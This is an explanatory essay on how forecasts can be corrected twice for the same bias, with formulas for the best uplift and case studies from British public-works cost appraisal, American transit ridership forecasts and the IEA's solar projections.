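# Correcting a forecast twice: uplifts applied to forecasters who have already adjusted for their known bias

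## What correcting a forecast twice means

Some groups of forecasters repeatedly miss in the same direction. Anyone with their record can calculate the average miss and add it to their next forecast, which works if the group keeps making the same mistake. But forecasters also read about their past misses, and once they have adjusted for them, an analyst who adds the average miss corrects the same bias a second time. The result can be less accurate than the forecast the group gave.

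Suppose a group's past forecasts were 20 too low on average, and the outcome it is now forecasting will be 100. Without a correction, the group would forecast 80. Its members have studied their record and correct for 70% of this bias, so they add 14 and publish 94. An analyst who knows about the bias but not the correction adds the full 20 and gets 114, turning a forecast that was 6 too low into one that is 14 too high.

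The *signed error* is the outcome minus the forecast, so a forecast that is too low has a positive error. *Bias* is the average signed error over many forecasts of the same kind. A forecaster who misses by +20 and then by −20 is inaccurate but, on that evidence, unbiased. An *uplift* is an amount or percentage that someone adds to a forecast to offset its past bias. The *raw forecast* is what the forecaster would have said without allowing for past misses (80 in the example), and the *published forecast* is the number released (94). The *embedded adjustment* is the difference between them (14). The *absorbed share*, a, is the embedded adjustment divided by the old bias (14/20, or 0.7). *Double correction* means applying an uplift for a bias that an embedded adjustment has already wholly or partly removed.

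Analysts risk correcting a forecast twice because they rarely see the raw forecast. A published forecast of 94 could come from a group that began at 80 and added 14, or from one that began at 94 and added nothing.

The plain uplift is common practice in economics. *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?* (2025) describes correcting the bank's forecasts by the average of the most recent forecast errors as the straightforward approach. *Debiasing forecasts* (2003) cites a number of studies in which removing systematic bias from judgmental forecasts made them more accurate. Governments also use uplifts, such as the well-known percentages in the Green Book, the British Treasury's guide to appraising public spending. A percentage uplift makes double correction slightly worse than a fixed one does, because it applies to a base that the forecaster has already enlarged.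 Raising 80 to 100 takes an uplift of 20, or 25%. If the forecaster has already raised the 80 to 94, adding 20 gives 114, while adding 25% gives 117.5.

### The error that remains

Let b be the past bias and let the analyst add a fraction c of it, so that c = 1 is a full uplift and c = 0 is none. If the old bias still holds for the raw forecast, the outcome will on average be the raw forecast plus b. The published forecast is the raw forecast plus ab. After the uplift it is the raw forecast plus ab plus cb. Subtracting the corrected forecast from the outcome leaves

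expected error = (1 − a − c)b.

With a = 0.7, c = 1 and b = 20 this is −14, as in the example. With no uplift it is +6.

A full uplift leaves a miss of size ab, and no uplift leaves one of size (1 − a)b, so the full uplift is more accurate only if a is below one half. An analyst choosing between adding the whole past miss and adding nothing therefore needs to know only whether the forecasters have already corrected for more than half of their old bias.

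The analyst can also choose other values of c. The remaining error is zero at c = 1 − a, which in the example means an uplift of 6. Any c between zero and 2(1 − a) reduces the error, so the analyst could add anything less than 12 to the published 94 and end up closer to 100. This range shrinks quickly as a rises. At a = 0.9, any uplift above 4 makes the forecast worse.

*Corrected Forecast Combinations* (Liu and Vasnev, 2026) includes a theorem that generalises this point. The amount to add to a forecast to minimise its mean squared error is its expected error, given everything known when the forecast is made. Every starting forecast, properly corrected on the same information, therefore ends at the same number. The raw forecast of 80 needs 20 added and the published forecast of 94 needs 6, so both become 100. Double correction adds the amount that suits the raw forecast to the published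 one.

A full uplift can be safe even when the forecasters are well aware of their record. Suppose they have made the same allowance for years and their *published* forecasts have still come in 20 too low on average. That 20 is the error left after the allowance, so adding all of it is right. An uplift risks correcting twice when the bias was measured before the forecasters began to adjust and is applied to forecasts they made afterwards.

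Margins for uncertainty can cause the same problem as uplifts, even when no one has decided to apply an uplift. Firms hold safety stock, which is spare inventory, to cover the random error in their sales forecasts. *Safety stock calculation with heteroscedastic, autocorrelated and heavy-tailed forecast errors* (2026) warns that a firm with over-optimistic forecasts may inflate its inventory twice, first by ordering enough to meet the overstated forecast and then by adding safety stock because it treats the overstatement as random error.

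### When the bias and the absorbed share are both uncertain

In practice the analyst isn't given a value for a and has to estimate b from a few past misses. If four independent misses have a standard deviation of 20, the estimate of b has a standard error of 10. The symbol s denotes this standard error, so the sampling variance is s².

The analyst now adds c times the *estimated* bias, which is b plus some sampling error. Assume for the moment that this sampling error has nothing to do with a. The expected squared error that remains, leaving aside the randomness of the new outcome itself, which no uplift can touch, is

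E[(1 − a)²]b² − 2c(1 − mean a)b² + c²(b² + s²).

Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives the best fraction:

c = (1 − mean a) × b²/(b² + s²).

The first factor is the share of the bias that the forecasters have probably left in place. The second reduces the estimate to allow for its noise. With a mean absorbed share of 0.5, b = 20 and s = 10, the factors are 0.5 and 400/500, or 0.8, so the best c is 0.4, which gives an uplift of about 8.

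Suppose the absorbed share a is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. The expected squared error is then 136 with no uplift, 236 with a full uplift and 56 with c = 0.4. The full uplift does worse than none even though the mean of a is one half, where the simple rule gives a tie. Sampling error lowers the threshold from its maximum of one half, so a full uplift beats none only if the mean of a is below ½(1 − s²/b²), which is 0.375 with these numbers.

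Uncertainty about a makes every option riskier, but the best c depends only on the mean of a. That helps when the published number is an average over a group. If half the members ignore the record and half adjust for it fully, the group's average forecast behaves like one from a single forecaster with a = 0.5. An uplift of half the bias would suit that average but none of the individual forecasts.

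In practice, the best c is lower for two reasons. First, the formula uses the true b, which the analyst doesn't have, and the square of an estimated bias overstates the true square by s² on average. An analyst whose estimate is 20 should put b² nearer 300 than 400, which makes the best c 0.375. Second, forecasters usually study the same few misses as the analyst. If those misses happened to exaggerate the bias, both the embedded adjustment and the uplift are too large. When forecasters adjust for a share of the estimated bias rather than the true bias, the best c becomes b²/(b² + s²) − mean a, or 0.3 in the worked case.

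Evidence from economic forecasts supports partial over full correction, but raises doubt about whether any correction will help. Croushore (2025), in *Improving Biased Forecasts in Real Time*, studied forecasts of corporate profits as a share of GDP from 1971 to 2023 in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running American survey. At each date he estimated the bias from the preceding five or ten years and added it to the next forecast, as an analyst at the time could have done. This full correction made the typical error (the root mean squared error) over 30% larger than with no correction. Adding half the estimated bias made it about 10% larger.

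Part of that harm probably came from a mismatch in the data. Croushore estimated the bias from figures that statisticians had since revised, mostly upwards, and then scored the forecasts against an early release. When he used the early release for both, the full correction made the forecasts only 3 to 5% worse. When he scored against the latest revised figures, a correction based on ten years of errors cut the typical error by nearly 7%. So the same uplift can help or hurt depending on which version of the figures the forecast is meant to predict. His main explanation for the failures, though, is that the bias changed a great deal over time and had often disappeared by the time anyone had measured it. Eva and Winkler (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation*, similarly found that across macroeconomic surveys in general, models that seem to predict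 forecasters' errors often do badly on new data. They found exceptions, notably a persistent average bias in forecasts of interest rates.

Liu and Vasnev are more hopeful, at least when the error is recent. In their opening example, which averages two models' monthly forecasts of airline passenger miles in 1953, adding half of each month's error to the next month's forecast cut the mean squared error from 150 to 103. They find that about one half is also a robust starting point for the survey of professional forecasters, though the gain largely disappears at a horizon of four quarters or when the correction uses an older error. The airline example also includes a correction for an error that had already gone away. In April the forecast was 20 too low, and adding half of March's error reduced the miss to 9.5. In May the uncorrected forecast was only 3 too high, but adding half of April's error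 made it 13 too high.

(Their one half is not an absorbed share. It measures how much of the last error tends to carry over into the next one.)

### How forecasters respond to a publicised miss

The value of *a* depends on what forecasters do when someone shows them their record. The table lists the possibilities for a raw forecast of 80, a past bias of 20 and an outcome of 100. The values of *a* for partial absorption, overshooting and shading are illustrative.

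| Response | a | Published forecast | Error with no uplift | Error after a full uplift | Best c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the record | 0 | 80 | +20 | 0 | 1 |
| Absorbs part of the bias | 0.7 | 94 | +6 | −14 | 0.3 |
| Absorbs all of it | 1 | 100 | 0 | −20 | 0 |
| Overshoots | 1.3 | 106 | −6 | −26 | −0.3 |
| Shades the other way, expecting an uplift | −0.5 | 70 | +30 | +10 | 1.5 |

Psychologists have observed the first four in the laboratory. A 1994 review by Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke, excerpted in Econlib's *Overcoming Bias*, surveyed experiments that warned people about a biasing influence. Some studies found no adjustment, some too little, some full correction and some overcorrection. In priming experiments, for example, people who have recently been thinking about kindness tend to rate a stranger as kinder than they otherwise would, but when they learn that something arbitrary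 put the idea in their minds, they often rate the stranger as less kind than normal.

*Overcorrection* reports a similar result with job candidates. One candidate had two positive letters of recommendation, and another had two positive letters and a negative one that turned out to be irrelevant. After setting the negative letter aside, participants rated the second candidate higher, though the valid evidence on the two was identical, because they adjusted for the letter by more than it had lowered their rating.

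The participants in these experiments were judging people and had no score to check themselves against. A forecaster with a published record knows the direction and rough size of past misses, which should make a sensible correction easier. I would therefore not use the experiments to estimate a for any real group. They do rule out the assumptions that forecasters who know about their bias must have corrected for it and that knowing about it changes nothing.

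Shading works differently, because it depends on what the forecaster expects the reader to do. The best evidence comes from experiments on conflicts of interest. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had participants estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from better-informed advisers, some of whom earned more when the estimate was too high. When the estimators were told this, the advisers exaggerated more. The estimators did not discount the advice enough to make up for it, and they earned less than estimators who had not been told. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, use the term "strategic exaggeration" for inflating advice to offset an expected discount. In a later experiment, a smaller group of advisers instead toned their advice down, fearing that blatant exaggeration would lose them all influence.

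The parallel with forecasting is loose. The advisers stood to gain financially from the bias, and some of them seem to have exaggerated more because they felt disclosure had made it acceptable. Still, a project sponsor who wants a low cost estimate and knows that a reviewer will add 20 has the same reason to start lower, and in that case the full uplift is too small.

A forecaster who now believes the answer is 100, but expects every reader to add 20, may publish 80. A forecaster who has learned nothing from their record would publish the same figure, and the full uplift is right for both. If readers hear that the first forecaster has learned from the record and stop adding the uplift, their estimates will be 20 too low.

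### Allowances and new facts

A forecaster can raise a forecast after a miss without adjusting for bias. In 2022, language models scored far above forecasters' predictions on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems. A forecaster who then raised the next year's prediction might simply have been updating the starting point. The new prediction contains an embedded adjustment only if the forecaster added something because their predictions are usually too low.

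The difference matters because new facts can change the likely outcome as well as the forecast. Suppose new evidence raises the raw forecast of the group at 80 to 94, and raises the likely outcome from 100 to 114. The group is still 20 too low and has made no allowance for its bias, so the full uplift is correct. An analyst who mistook the rise from 80 to 94 for such an allowance would wrongly withhold most of the uplift.

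Learning can also remove the cause of the bias. If the group finds the factor that its old method left out, its raw forecast may be only 8 too low. Adding the old uplift of 20 then makes it 12 too high. Strictly, this is an out-of-date uplift and not a double correction, since the group made no allowance for its record, but the harm is the same. Such learning seems to be common among professional economists. Croushore's results are consistent with biases appearing when the economy changes and fading once forecasters understand the change. *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?* looks at American inflation forecasts from 1970 to 2021 and concludes that forecasters do not repeat the same systematic errors.

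Asking the forecasters which of these they did will not always settle the question. *Mental Contamination and the Debiasing Problem* (2002) argues that people often know their final judgment without knowing how they formed it. A sincere forecaster may therefore misreport the size of an allowance or fail to notice one. Estimating *a* requires other evidence, such as how the forecasts changed when no new facts had arrived.

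### Arrival dates

Everything so far concerns quantities, where a forecaster who underestimates progress gives too low a number, so the signed error (the outcome minus the forecast) is positive. When the forecast is a date, underestimating progress means naming too late a year, so the error is negative and the "uplift" subtracts years from the forecast.

Say a raw forecast puts an invention in 2040, past forecasts of this kind have given dates ten years too late, and the invention will arrive in 2030. The bias is −10. Forecasters who correct for 70% of this bias publish 2033, which is three years late. An analyst who then subtracts the full ten years gets 2023, which is seven years early. The earlier formula for the remaining error still holds if b keeps its minus sign. If the forecasters published in 2026, the analyst's date had already passed without the invention arriving, so the mistake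 is easy to spot.

Forecasts of dates have a further problem that forecasts of quantities mostly lack, which is that an event that has not happened yet has no signed error. For example, forecasters might place ten inventions in 2040, some of which will arrive early and some late. In 2030 an analyst can score only those that have already arrived, all at least ten years early. The measured bias is then strongly negative even if the ten forecasts are right on average. An uplift based on that record would be too large even if the forecasters had not already adjusted for any of their bias.

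## Optimism-bias uplifts and contingencies on British public works

British governments have applied uplifts to the cost of public works since 2003, when HM Treasury issued guidance on *optimism bias*, the tendency of project appraisers to underestimate costs and durations and overestimate benefits. The uplift adds the average past overrun to a new estimate. Budgets also include an older safeguard, *contingency*, which is money set aside for risks. An appraiser who uses both may correct the estimate twice, depending on what the uplift percentages measure.

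### Where the 66% came from

The evidence behind the 2003 guidance came from Mott MacDonald, an engineering consultancy. Hansard (2001) records a minister telling Parliament that the firm would measure cost overruns, delays and benefit shortfalls in major public procurement over 20 years, in sectors including defence, health, prisons and transport. The firm delivered *Review of Large Public Procurement in the UK* (2002) in July 2002. It covered 50 major projects from 1982 to 2002, each costing over £40m, according to the summary in *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* (2024), the Department for Transport's official guidance on costing transport schemes.

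The Treasury turned the results into percentage uplifts for broad types of project, intended for appraisers who lack better data of their own (*Green Book supplementary guidance*, 2013). For the capital cost of a non-standard civil engineering project, the "upper bound" is 66%. This is the starting uplift for a project at an early stage, and it reflects the average past overrun rather than a worst case. The lower bound, 6%, is the uplift that managers can aim for by contract award if they manage risk well.

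An overrun is the difference between the estimated and the final cost, whatever caused it. Suppose ten past projects each had an estimate of £100m. Five of them hit bad ground, which added £40m to each, and omissions and design changes added £46m to each of the ten. The average final cost was £166m, an overrun of 66%, and £20m of that overrun came from bad ground. An appraiser who adds 66% to the next £100m estimate has already allowed for the average cost of bad ground. Adding a £20m contingency for bad ground as well gives £186m, which is £20m too much.

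The answer changes if the ten old estimates already included a £20m contingency. The projects then overran by 66% despite the contingency, so the next estimate needs both the contingency and the uplift. An uplift therefore belongs on the same kind of estimate that analysts used to measure the overruns.

Appraisers had estimated all 50 of Mott MacDonald's projects before the Treasury told anyone to correct for optimism, so applying the resulting percentages could correct forecasts twice if estimators have since begun to adjust. In *The Green Book* (2026), the Treasury partly guards against this by asking public bodies to base their uplifts on their own record of forecast errors and to use the generic percentages only if they have none. A body that uses recent projects will measure any error left after the adjustments its estimators already make.

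### The Treasury's 2026 example

In June 2026 the Treasury published *Examples of appraisal calculations*, a set of short worked examples. One uses an invented civil engineering project, Option Spruce, to show how an uplift should shrink as a project develops.

Spruce has an estimated capital cost of £100m. Because it is non-standard civil engineering and its sponsors have no better evidence, they apply the 66% uplift, which brings the total to £166m.

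Later the appraisers identify a risk that would add £30m to the cost, and find a £10m measure that prevents it entirely. The £10m is now a definite expense, so the estimate rises to £110m. The risk can no longer occur, so they subtract its £30m from the uplift, leaving £36m. No other identified risks remain, so the contingency is also £36m. The cost including contingency is now £146m, which is £20m less than before.

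This correctly avoids one kind of double correction. If the appraisers had kept the full £66m, they would have paid £10m to prevent the risk and still budgeted £30m for it.

In its example, the Treasury subtracts the full £30m that the risk would cost if it materialised, and gives no probability. But an average overrun includes each risk only as often as it occurred. If this risk had a 50% chance of happening, it would account for only £15m of the £66m uplift, and preventing it should reduce the uplift to £51m. The total would then be £161m, £15m more than the example's £146m. Subtracting the full cost of every prevented risk can reduce the uplift to zero long before the project is safe. The Green Book's instruction to reduce the uplift "in proportion to the level of risk prevented" allows the more cautious method of weighting each cost by its probability.

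British proposals have an *economic case*, which weighs costs and benefits to society, and a *financial case*, which deals with public money. The example puts the £110m in the economic case and the £36m in the financial case. Read literally, this leaves the remaining uplift out of the comparison of costs and benefits, although the Green Book requires appraisers to adjust for optimism bias there. An appraiser who copied the layout could correct too little in the economic case and, as the next calculation shows, too much in the financial case.

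### A risk identified but not prevented

The Treasury's formula for contingency is the remaining uplift plus the value of any remaining risk. In the Spruce example the second term is zero, so the formula gives a sensible answer. Suppose instead that the appraisers identify the same £30m risk and can't prevent it.

Only *prevented* risks reduce the uplift under the formula, so the uplift stays at £66m. The remaining risk adds £30m, which brings the contingency to £96m and the total to £196m. The total was £166m before anyone noticed the risk. It rose because the appraisers learned more about the project, although the project itself had not changed.

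The February 2026 Green Book confirms this reading. It defines contingency with the same two terms and describes the remaining uplift as the original uplift minus the risks that appraisers have prevented. The formula therefore counts a listed risk twice if past projects faced similar ones, once in the average overrun and once by name. In the remaining-error formula, listing the risk has absorbed 30/66 of the old bias, so adding the full uplift overshoots by £30m.

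A consistent version would move every identified risk out of the uplift, whether or not anyone has prevented it, and then add back the risks that remain. For Spruce, that gives £36m of general uplift plus £30m for the named risk, which again totals £66m. The table compares the two methods and includes a case in which the appraisers spend £5m to halve the risk. All figures are in millions of pounds and value the risk at its full £30m, as the Treasury does.

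| What happens to the risk | Estimate | Contingency, Treasury formula | Total | Contingency, consistent version | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody identifies it | 100 | 66 | 166 | 66 | 166 |
| Identified, prevented for £10m | 110 | 36 | 146 | 36 | 146 |
| Identified, halved for £5m | 105 | 66 | 171 | 51 | 156 |
| Identified, left in place | 100 | 96 | 196 | 66 | 166 |

In the third row, the appraisers have removed half of the risk, but the Treasury's formula gives the same contingency as if no one had found it. The excess always equals the value of the risk that remains. This also gives a sponsor who wants a low total an incentive not to write the risk down.

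Some risks justify an addition to the full uplift. If Spruce has to cross an old munitions site and few of the 50 projects faced a similar hazard, the average overrun includes little or nothing for it, so the appraisers could reasonably add most of its expected cost. But the formula treats unusual and ordinary risks the same way.

The Treasury advises departments to use the contingency figure to estimate potential liabilities and the reserves they may need. It advises against giving the money to the project, because the government insures itself. A doubled allowance therefore need not increase what project managers can spend, which limits the practical damage. Across many projects, though, it would make a department hold back reserves that it could use elsewhere.

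### Allowances hidden in the estimate

An unrecorded allowance in the base estimate is a harder problem than a named risk, which is at least visible.

Suppose an estimator, working in the same way as for the old estimates, arrives at £100m. Knowing that such projects overrun, the estimator raises every item by 20% without saying so and submits £120m. The appraiser takes this for an ordinary base estimate and applies the 66% uplift, which gives about £199m. The figure should have been £166m, which is the original £100m plus the uplift. Of the £33m excess, £20m is the hidden allowance and £13m is the uplift on it.

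For an appraiser who discovers the 20%, the correct uplift is about 38%, which takes £120m to £166m. Subtracting the 20% from 66% and applying the remaining 46% to £120m gives £175m, which is too high.

If estimators had always added 20%, the full 66% uplift would be right. An appraiser therefore needs to know how past estimates were made as well as the current estimate, but few have a record of this.

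Estimators have reasons to bias their figures both up and down. In six case studies summarised in the Department for Transport's guidance, including Crossrail and Heathrow Airport, the Infrastructure Risk Group found that sponsors underestimated costs to win approval. It also found that slow procedures for releasing funds encouraged excessive contingencies, since managers who expect trouble getting more money later ask for too much at the start. An appraiser who sees only the total can't tell which motive affected it more.

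### Transport schemes and the choice between two corrections

The Department for Transport's rule for combining risks with uplifts is clearer than the Treasury's formula. Its May 2024 guidance starts from a *base cost*, which includes the scheme's basic costs and realistic price changes but no allowance for risk. Appraisers then make two separate estimates from it.

The first comes from a *quantified risk assessment*. The project team lists the risks, estimates the cost and probability of each, and calculates the average outcome. The Department requires this for every scheme with a base cost above £5m in 2010 prices. The second comes from *reference class forecasting*, in which the appraiser sets aside the details of the project and applies the average overrun from similar completed projects. The Department wants to see both, but only one can be used as the cost in the appraisal.

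The Department's worked example is a local road with a base cost of £24.60m. The risk assessment adds £4.50m, for a total of £29.10m. The standard 23% uplift on the base cost gives £30.25m. The Department attributes the £1.15m difference to unforeseen risks and reports the higher figure.

Applying the 23% to the risk-adjusted cost would have given £35.8m. Under the earlier rules, appraisers applied the uplift in that order, after adjusting for risk. An older version of the Department for Transport guidance, preserved by the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry, combined the base cost, an adjustment for risk and an adjustment for optimism bias in a single estimate. In July 2021 the Department told appraisers to apply uplifts to the base cost instead of the mean cost from the risk assessment, as it explained in its *Forthcoming change note to Active Mode Appraisal Toolkit*.

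The older method corrected twice when it added an uplift measured from base costs to an estimate that already included a risk allowance. If analysts had instead measured past overruns from risk-adjusted estimates, the uplift would have covered only what the risk assessments missed. The Department still lets sponsors add their own uplift to a risk-adjusted cost if they have strong evidence for it, because such an uplift may treat the project's risks differently from the standard uplifts.

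In the road example, the risk assessment already covers about 80% of the bias implied by the uplift (£4.50m out of £5.66m). Adding the full uplift on top would overestimate the cost by much more than leaving it out would underestimate it. The Department's either-or rule avoids both errors, because choosing the uplift means going back to the base cost and discarding the allowance already made. The rule works only if the base cost contains no hidden allowances.

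The same example includes two corrections that can both be applied without double counting. After applying the 23%, the appraiser adds 4.3% because forecasters on past projects also underestimated how fast project costs would rise compared with general inflation. This raises the estimate from £30.25m to £31.55m. Analysts had measured the 23% after removing inflation, so it doesn't already correct for this second error.

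### The data behind the transport uplifts

The Department's current approach is based on a 2020 study by the consultancy Oxford Global Projects, which used data from 2,522 rail, road, bridge and tunnel projects. The Department commissioned an outside review of the research, *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research* (De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2021). The recommended uplifts fall as a scheme moves from an early outline (stage 1) to a detailed plan (stage 2) and a full business case (stage 3).

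| Type of project | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 46% | 23% | 20% |
| Rail | 56% | 33% | 30% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 55% | 32% | 28% |
| Stations and other buildings | 70% | 48% | 44% |
| IT systems | 69% | 50% | 42% |
| Land and property | 33% | 14% | 0% |
| Rolling stock | 61% | 38% | 35% |

Most of the fall in the uplift comes between the first two stages. For a road, it halves from 46% at stage 1 to 23% at stage 2, then drops by only three points. It falls early because sponsors learn more about the project as they settle the design. An appraiser who applied the stage 1 uplift to a stage 2 estimate would correct for errors that the sponsors had already removed.

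These percentages are averages, raised by a minority of projects with very large overruns. For roads at stage 2, the average overrun was 23%, and about 60% of comparable projects overran by that much or less. Around a fifth finished no more than roughly 2% over their base cost, while a quarter overran by 44% or more. A single road that costs less than its uplifted estimate is therefore not evidence that the uplift was too large.

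Small rail projects need a different uplift. For those below about £7m, the Department prefers the results of De Reyck and colleagues' 2015 study of 2,050 Network Rail projects from 2009 to 2014. It found that enhancements were riskier than renewals, and that risk also depended on how complex the project was and how mature its estimate was. An uplift derived from large new railways would overcorrect the estimate for a routine renewal even if its estimators had made no allowance for bias.

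The Department lets sponsors reduce the standard uplift if they can draw on a large database of similar schemes, allow for risks they can't itemise and have independent experts check the estimate. It cites Highways England's framework for controlling its projects as a successful case. Without such evidence, it doesn't expect an uplift below the one for the next stage. For a road at stage 1, this rule implies a floor of 23%, but the Department's own example gives 46%, a difference of £23m on a £100m road.

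These rules are workable because the adjustments are recorded separately. In the worked example, the base cost, risk allowance and uplift each have their own column. The Department also asks sponsors to document each step and encourages them to collect estimated and final costs at every milestone. A later analyst can then recover the raw forecast, which would be impossible from the total alone.

The Department also keeps optimism-bias uplifts out of project budgets. It uses them only in the economic case, to test whether a scheme would still be worthwhile if costs overran as they have in the past. Contingencies in the financial case come from the risk assessment. The project might hold enough to cover the average outcome, and the organisation above it might hold enough to cover 80% of outcomes, so that managers have a reason to control costs.

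This conflicts with the Treasury's 2026 formula, which puts the remaining uplift inside the contingency in the financial case. In April 2026 the Department announced changes to follow the new Green Book (*Forthcoming change*, 2026), but they concern discount rates, private finance and similar matters, and do not resolve the conflict. The Department has replaced its May 2024 guidance, according to its web page *TAG unit A1-2 scheme costs*, so the percentages in the table may be out of date.

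### The danger of removing uplifts too soon

The arguments so far all support smaller corrections. But sponsors might claim to have corrected for their optimism, persuade the government to drop the uplift and then overrun as before.

The Department wants some general uplift to remain even when a project has identified its risks well, because the same pressures can distort both the base cost and the risk assessment. A team that wants its railway approved may underestimate the price of concrete, and it may also leave an awkward risk off its list of risks or give it too low a probability. Replacing an outside record of overruns with the team's own list then removes the correction for bias along with the double counting.

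There is little evidence that base estimates have improved. Flyvbjerg and two colleagues studied 258 transport projects in 20 countries and concluded in 2002 that cost underestimation had not decreased over the previous 70 years. Their data stopped in 1998, so the study can't show whether the British uplifts later changed behaviour. It does show that forecasters can fail to adjust even after decades of overruns. Britain's National Audit Office found in 2013, ten years after the Treasury's guidance, that optimism bias persisted in government projects.

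The 2020 study found optimism at every stage of a project, including the last one before construction, which is strong evidence against assuming that a detailed plan needs no correction. It is weaker evidence about today's estimators, because the sample includes only finished projects, whose estimates may be many years old. The falling uplifts in the table show that estimates improve as a particular scheme develops, but a new scheme today could still start out as optimistic as one did in 1990.

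The budget for HS2, the high-speed railway from London to Birmingham, listed its contingencies separately, but they were still too small. When the government approved construction in 2020, it gave HS2 Ltd, the public company building the line, a target cost of £40.3bn in 2019 prices, including £5.6bn of contingency that the company controlled. The government held a further £4.3bn of contingency itself, bringing the total budget to £44.6bn. Anyone applying an uplift could therefore separate the contingencies from the underlying estimate of £34.7bn.

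The two contingencies together came to 29% of that underlying cost, close to the 30% that the Department now recommends for rail at the same stage. An analyst who ignored them and added 30% to the whole £44.6bn would have reached £58bn, apparently correcting twice for the same bias. By 2023, however, HS2 Ltd estimated the cost at between £49bn and £57bn in the same prices, and most of that range is closer to £58bn than to the official budget.

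HS2 is only one project, so it can't validate a rule, and it was larger and more complicated than nearly everything in the reference class. In hindsight, the appraisers' mistake was to assume that such an unusual railway would have a typical overrun. The Department's guidance has a better remedy than stacking two allowances. When the risk assessment gives a higher cost than the standard uplift does, the Department suggests choosing a larger uplift from the upper part of the distribution, or building a new reference class of projects with similar risks.

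### American transit forecasts after 1989

British data don't show how much forecasters corrected for the old bias once it became public. American forecasts of transit ridership come closer to showing this, because the federal government checked again after a well-known embarrassment.

In 1989 Don Pickrell, an economist at the US Department of Transportation, compared forecasts with results for ten federally funded urban rail projects. Nine had ridership forecasts that he could compare with actual use, and all nine were too high. Weekday ridership fell short of the forecast by between 28% (Washington) and 85% (Miami), with an average shortfall of 65%. Correcting a new forecast for that average error would mean cutting it by 65%.

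The Federal Transit Administration, which funds such projects, repeated the exercise in 2003 and 2008 for lines that had opened since. Most lines still fell short of their forecasts, but the average shortfall was roughly a third in the 2003 study and roughly a quarter in the 2008 study. The bias persisted after it was publicised, but by 2008 it had shrunk by well over half.

Suppose an analyst had applied the 1989 correction to a later forecast of 10,000 daily passengers, reducing it to 3,500. If the line attracted 6,700, a shortfall of about a third, the original forecast would be 3,300 too high and the corrected one 3,200 too low, so the correction would barely have reduced the error. If the shortfall were a quarter, less than half what Pickrell's figures suggested, the line would carry 7,500 passengers. The original forecast would then be 2,500 too high and the corrected one 4,000 too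 low.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from forecasters allowing for their past errors. Federal officials examined the forecasts more closely after 1989, and planners gained better models and survey data, which would have made the raw forecasts more accurate. Many of the later projects also extended existing lines, where planners already knew the ridership. The 1989 correction would have been too large for the later lines whichever explanation is right, but a city building its first railway might still have needed most of it.

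## Solar and hydrogen forecasts after the solar misses

Officials took more than a decade to check American transit forecasters' work again. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly wealthy governments on energy, publishes new solar projections every year, so readers can see what it did after each miss.

The International Energy Agency's best-known report, the *World Energy Outlook*, projects how much solar capacity the world will add each year, in gigawatts (GW). pv magazine's *IEA's World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025) describes a review of the editions since 1993, which found that even the scenarios most favourable to renewables had vastly underestimated solar.

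Auke Hoekstra, a Dutch researcher, made the pattern famous with a chart. One steep line shows the solar capacity that the world added each year, and a nearly flat line branches off it for each edition of the Outlook. The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey explains in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* that each year the agency moved its starting point up to the latest actual figure, then projected that additions would stay at about that level. The 2018 edition's baseline even projected that additions would fall to 90 GW a year by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The world added 605 GW in 2025, according to the agency's own data in pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026).

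The agency must have known its forecasting record. After the 2015 Outlook, the technologist Ramez Naam complained in pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics* that every year the agency found its old forecasts too low and raised the new ones only slightly. The Energy Watch Group, which published its own charts of the misses, accused the agency of steering investment towards fossil fuels and nuclear power. General news outlets covered Hoekstra's chart. PV Tech's *Is the IEA continuing to downplay global solar growth?* (2019) argued that the agency's solar forecasts should come with a warning about their history, in effect advising readers to adjust them upward.

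The agency usually defends the Outlook by saying that its scenarios are not forecasts. Each shows what would follow from a given set of policies, and governments often strengthened their support for solar afterwards. The defence is fair, but an analyst who needs a prediction still has to decide how far to adjust the published number. The defence also doesn't cover the agency's annual *Renewables* reports, whose main case the agency calls a forecast.

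Commercial forecasters also underestimated solar. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* reports that the consultancy Wood Mackenzie predicted in 2019 that yearly installations would peak at 120 to 125 GW through 2024, but they reached about 135 GW in 2020. That year the research firm BloombergNEF expected 124 to 157 GW in 2021, and it later raised that range to 160 to 209 GW.

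### What the yearly increases meant

The agency raised its figures year after year, but on Koomey's account it was mostly updating its starting point, not allowing for its bias.

Solar additions grew from about 135 GW in 2020 to 605 GW in 2025, an average of 35% a year. Suppose growth had been exactly 35% each year and a forecaster had always predicted no change from the year before. It would have forecast 135 GW for 2021, when the outcome was 182 GW, and 182 GW for 2022, when the outcome was 246 GW. The forecast rose by 35%, but the outcome was still 35% above it, so the absorbed share is zero. Adding the full 35% to each forecast would have made both correct.

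The agency raised its wind and solar forecasts by unusually large amounts in May 2021. Carbon Brief's *'Exceptional new normal'* reports that the forecast for 2022 was 30% higher than the one made in November 2020, and the forecast for 2021 was nearly 40% higher than the one made in May 2020. Some of the second increase reversed the agency's mistaken expectation that Covid-19 would hit renewables badly, so that part was a response to new facts rather than an allowance for past misses.

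### The uplift applied to later editions

The two increases average 35%, the same as solar's average growth rate. An analyst who treated them as past misses might reasonably have applied a 35% uplift to later forecasts.

The October 2025 edition would have made that uplift especially tempting, because the IEA, already known for forecasting too low, cut its forecast. In *Renewable electricity*, a chapter of that edition, the agency expected the world to add about 4,600 GW of renewable capacity between 2025 and 2030, which was 248 GW, or 5%, less than it had expected a year earlier. Solar accounted for over 70% of the cut. The agency lowered its forecast for American solar by almost 40%, mainly because the government was ending tax credits early and restricting permits. It also expected Chinese developers to make lower profits after their government replaced guaranteed prices with competitive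 auctions in June 2025.

pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025) gives the yearly path for solar: nearly 600 GW in 2025, slightly less from 2026 to 2028, over 600 GW in 2029 and close to 700 GW in 2030.

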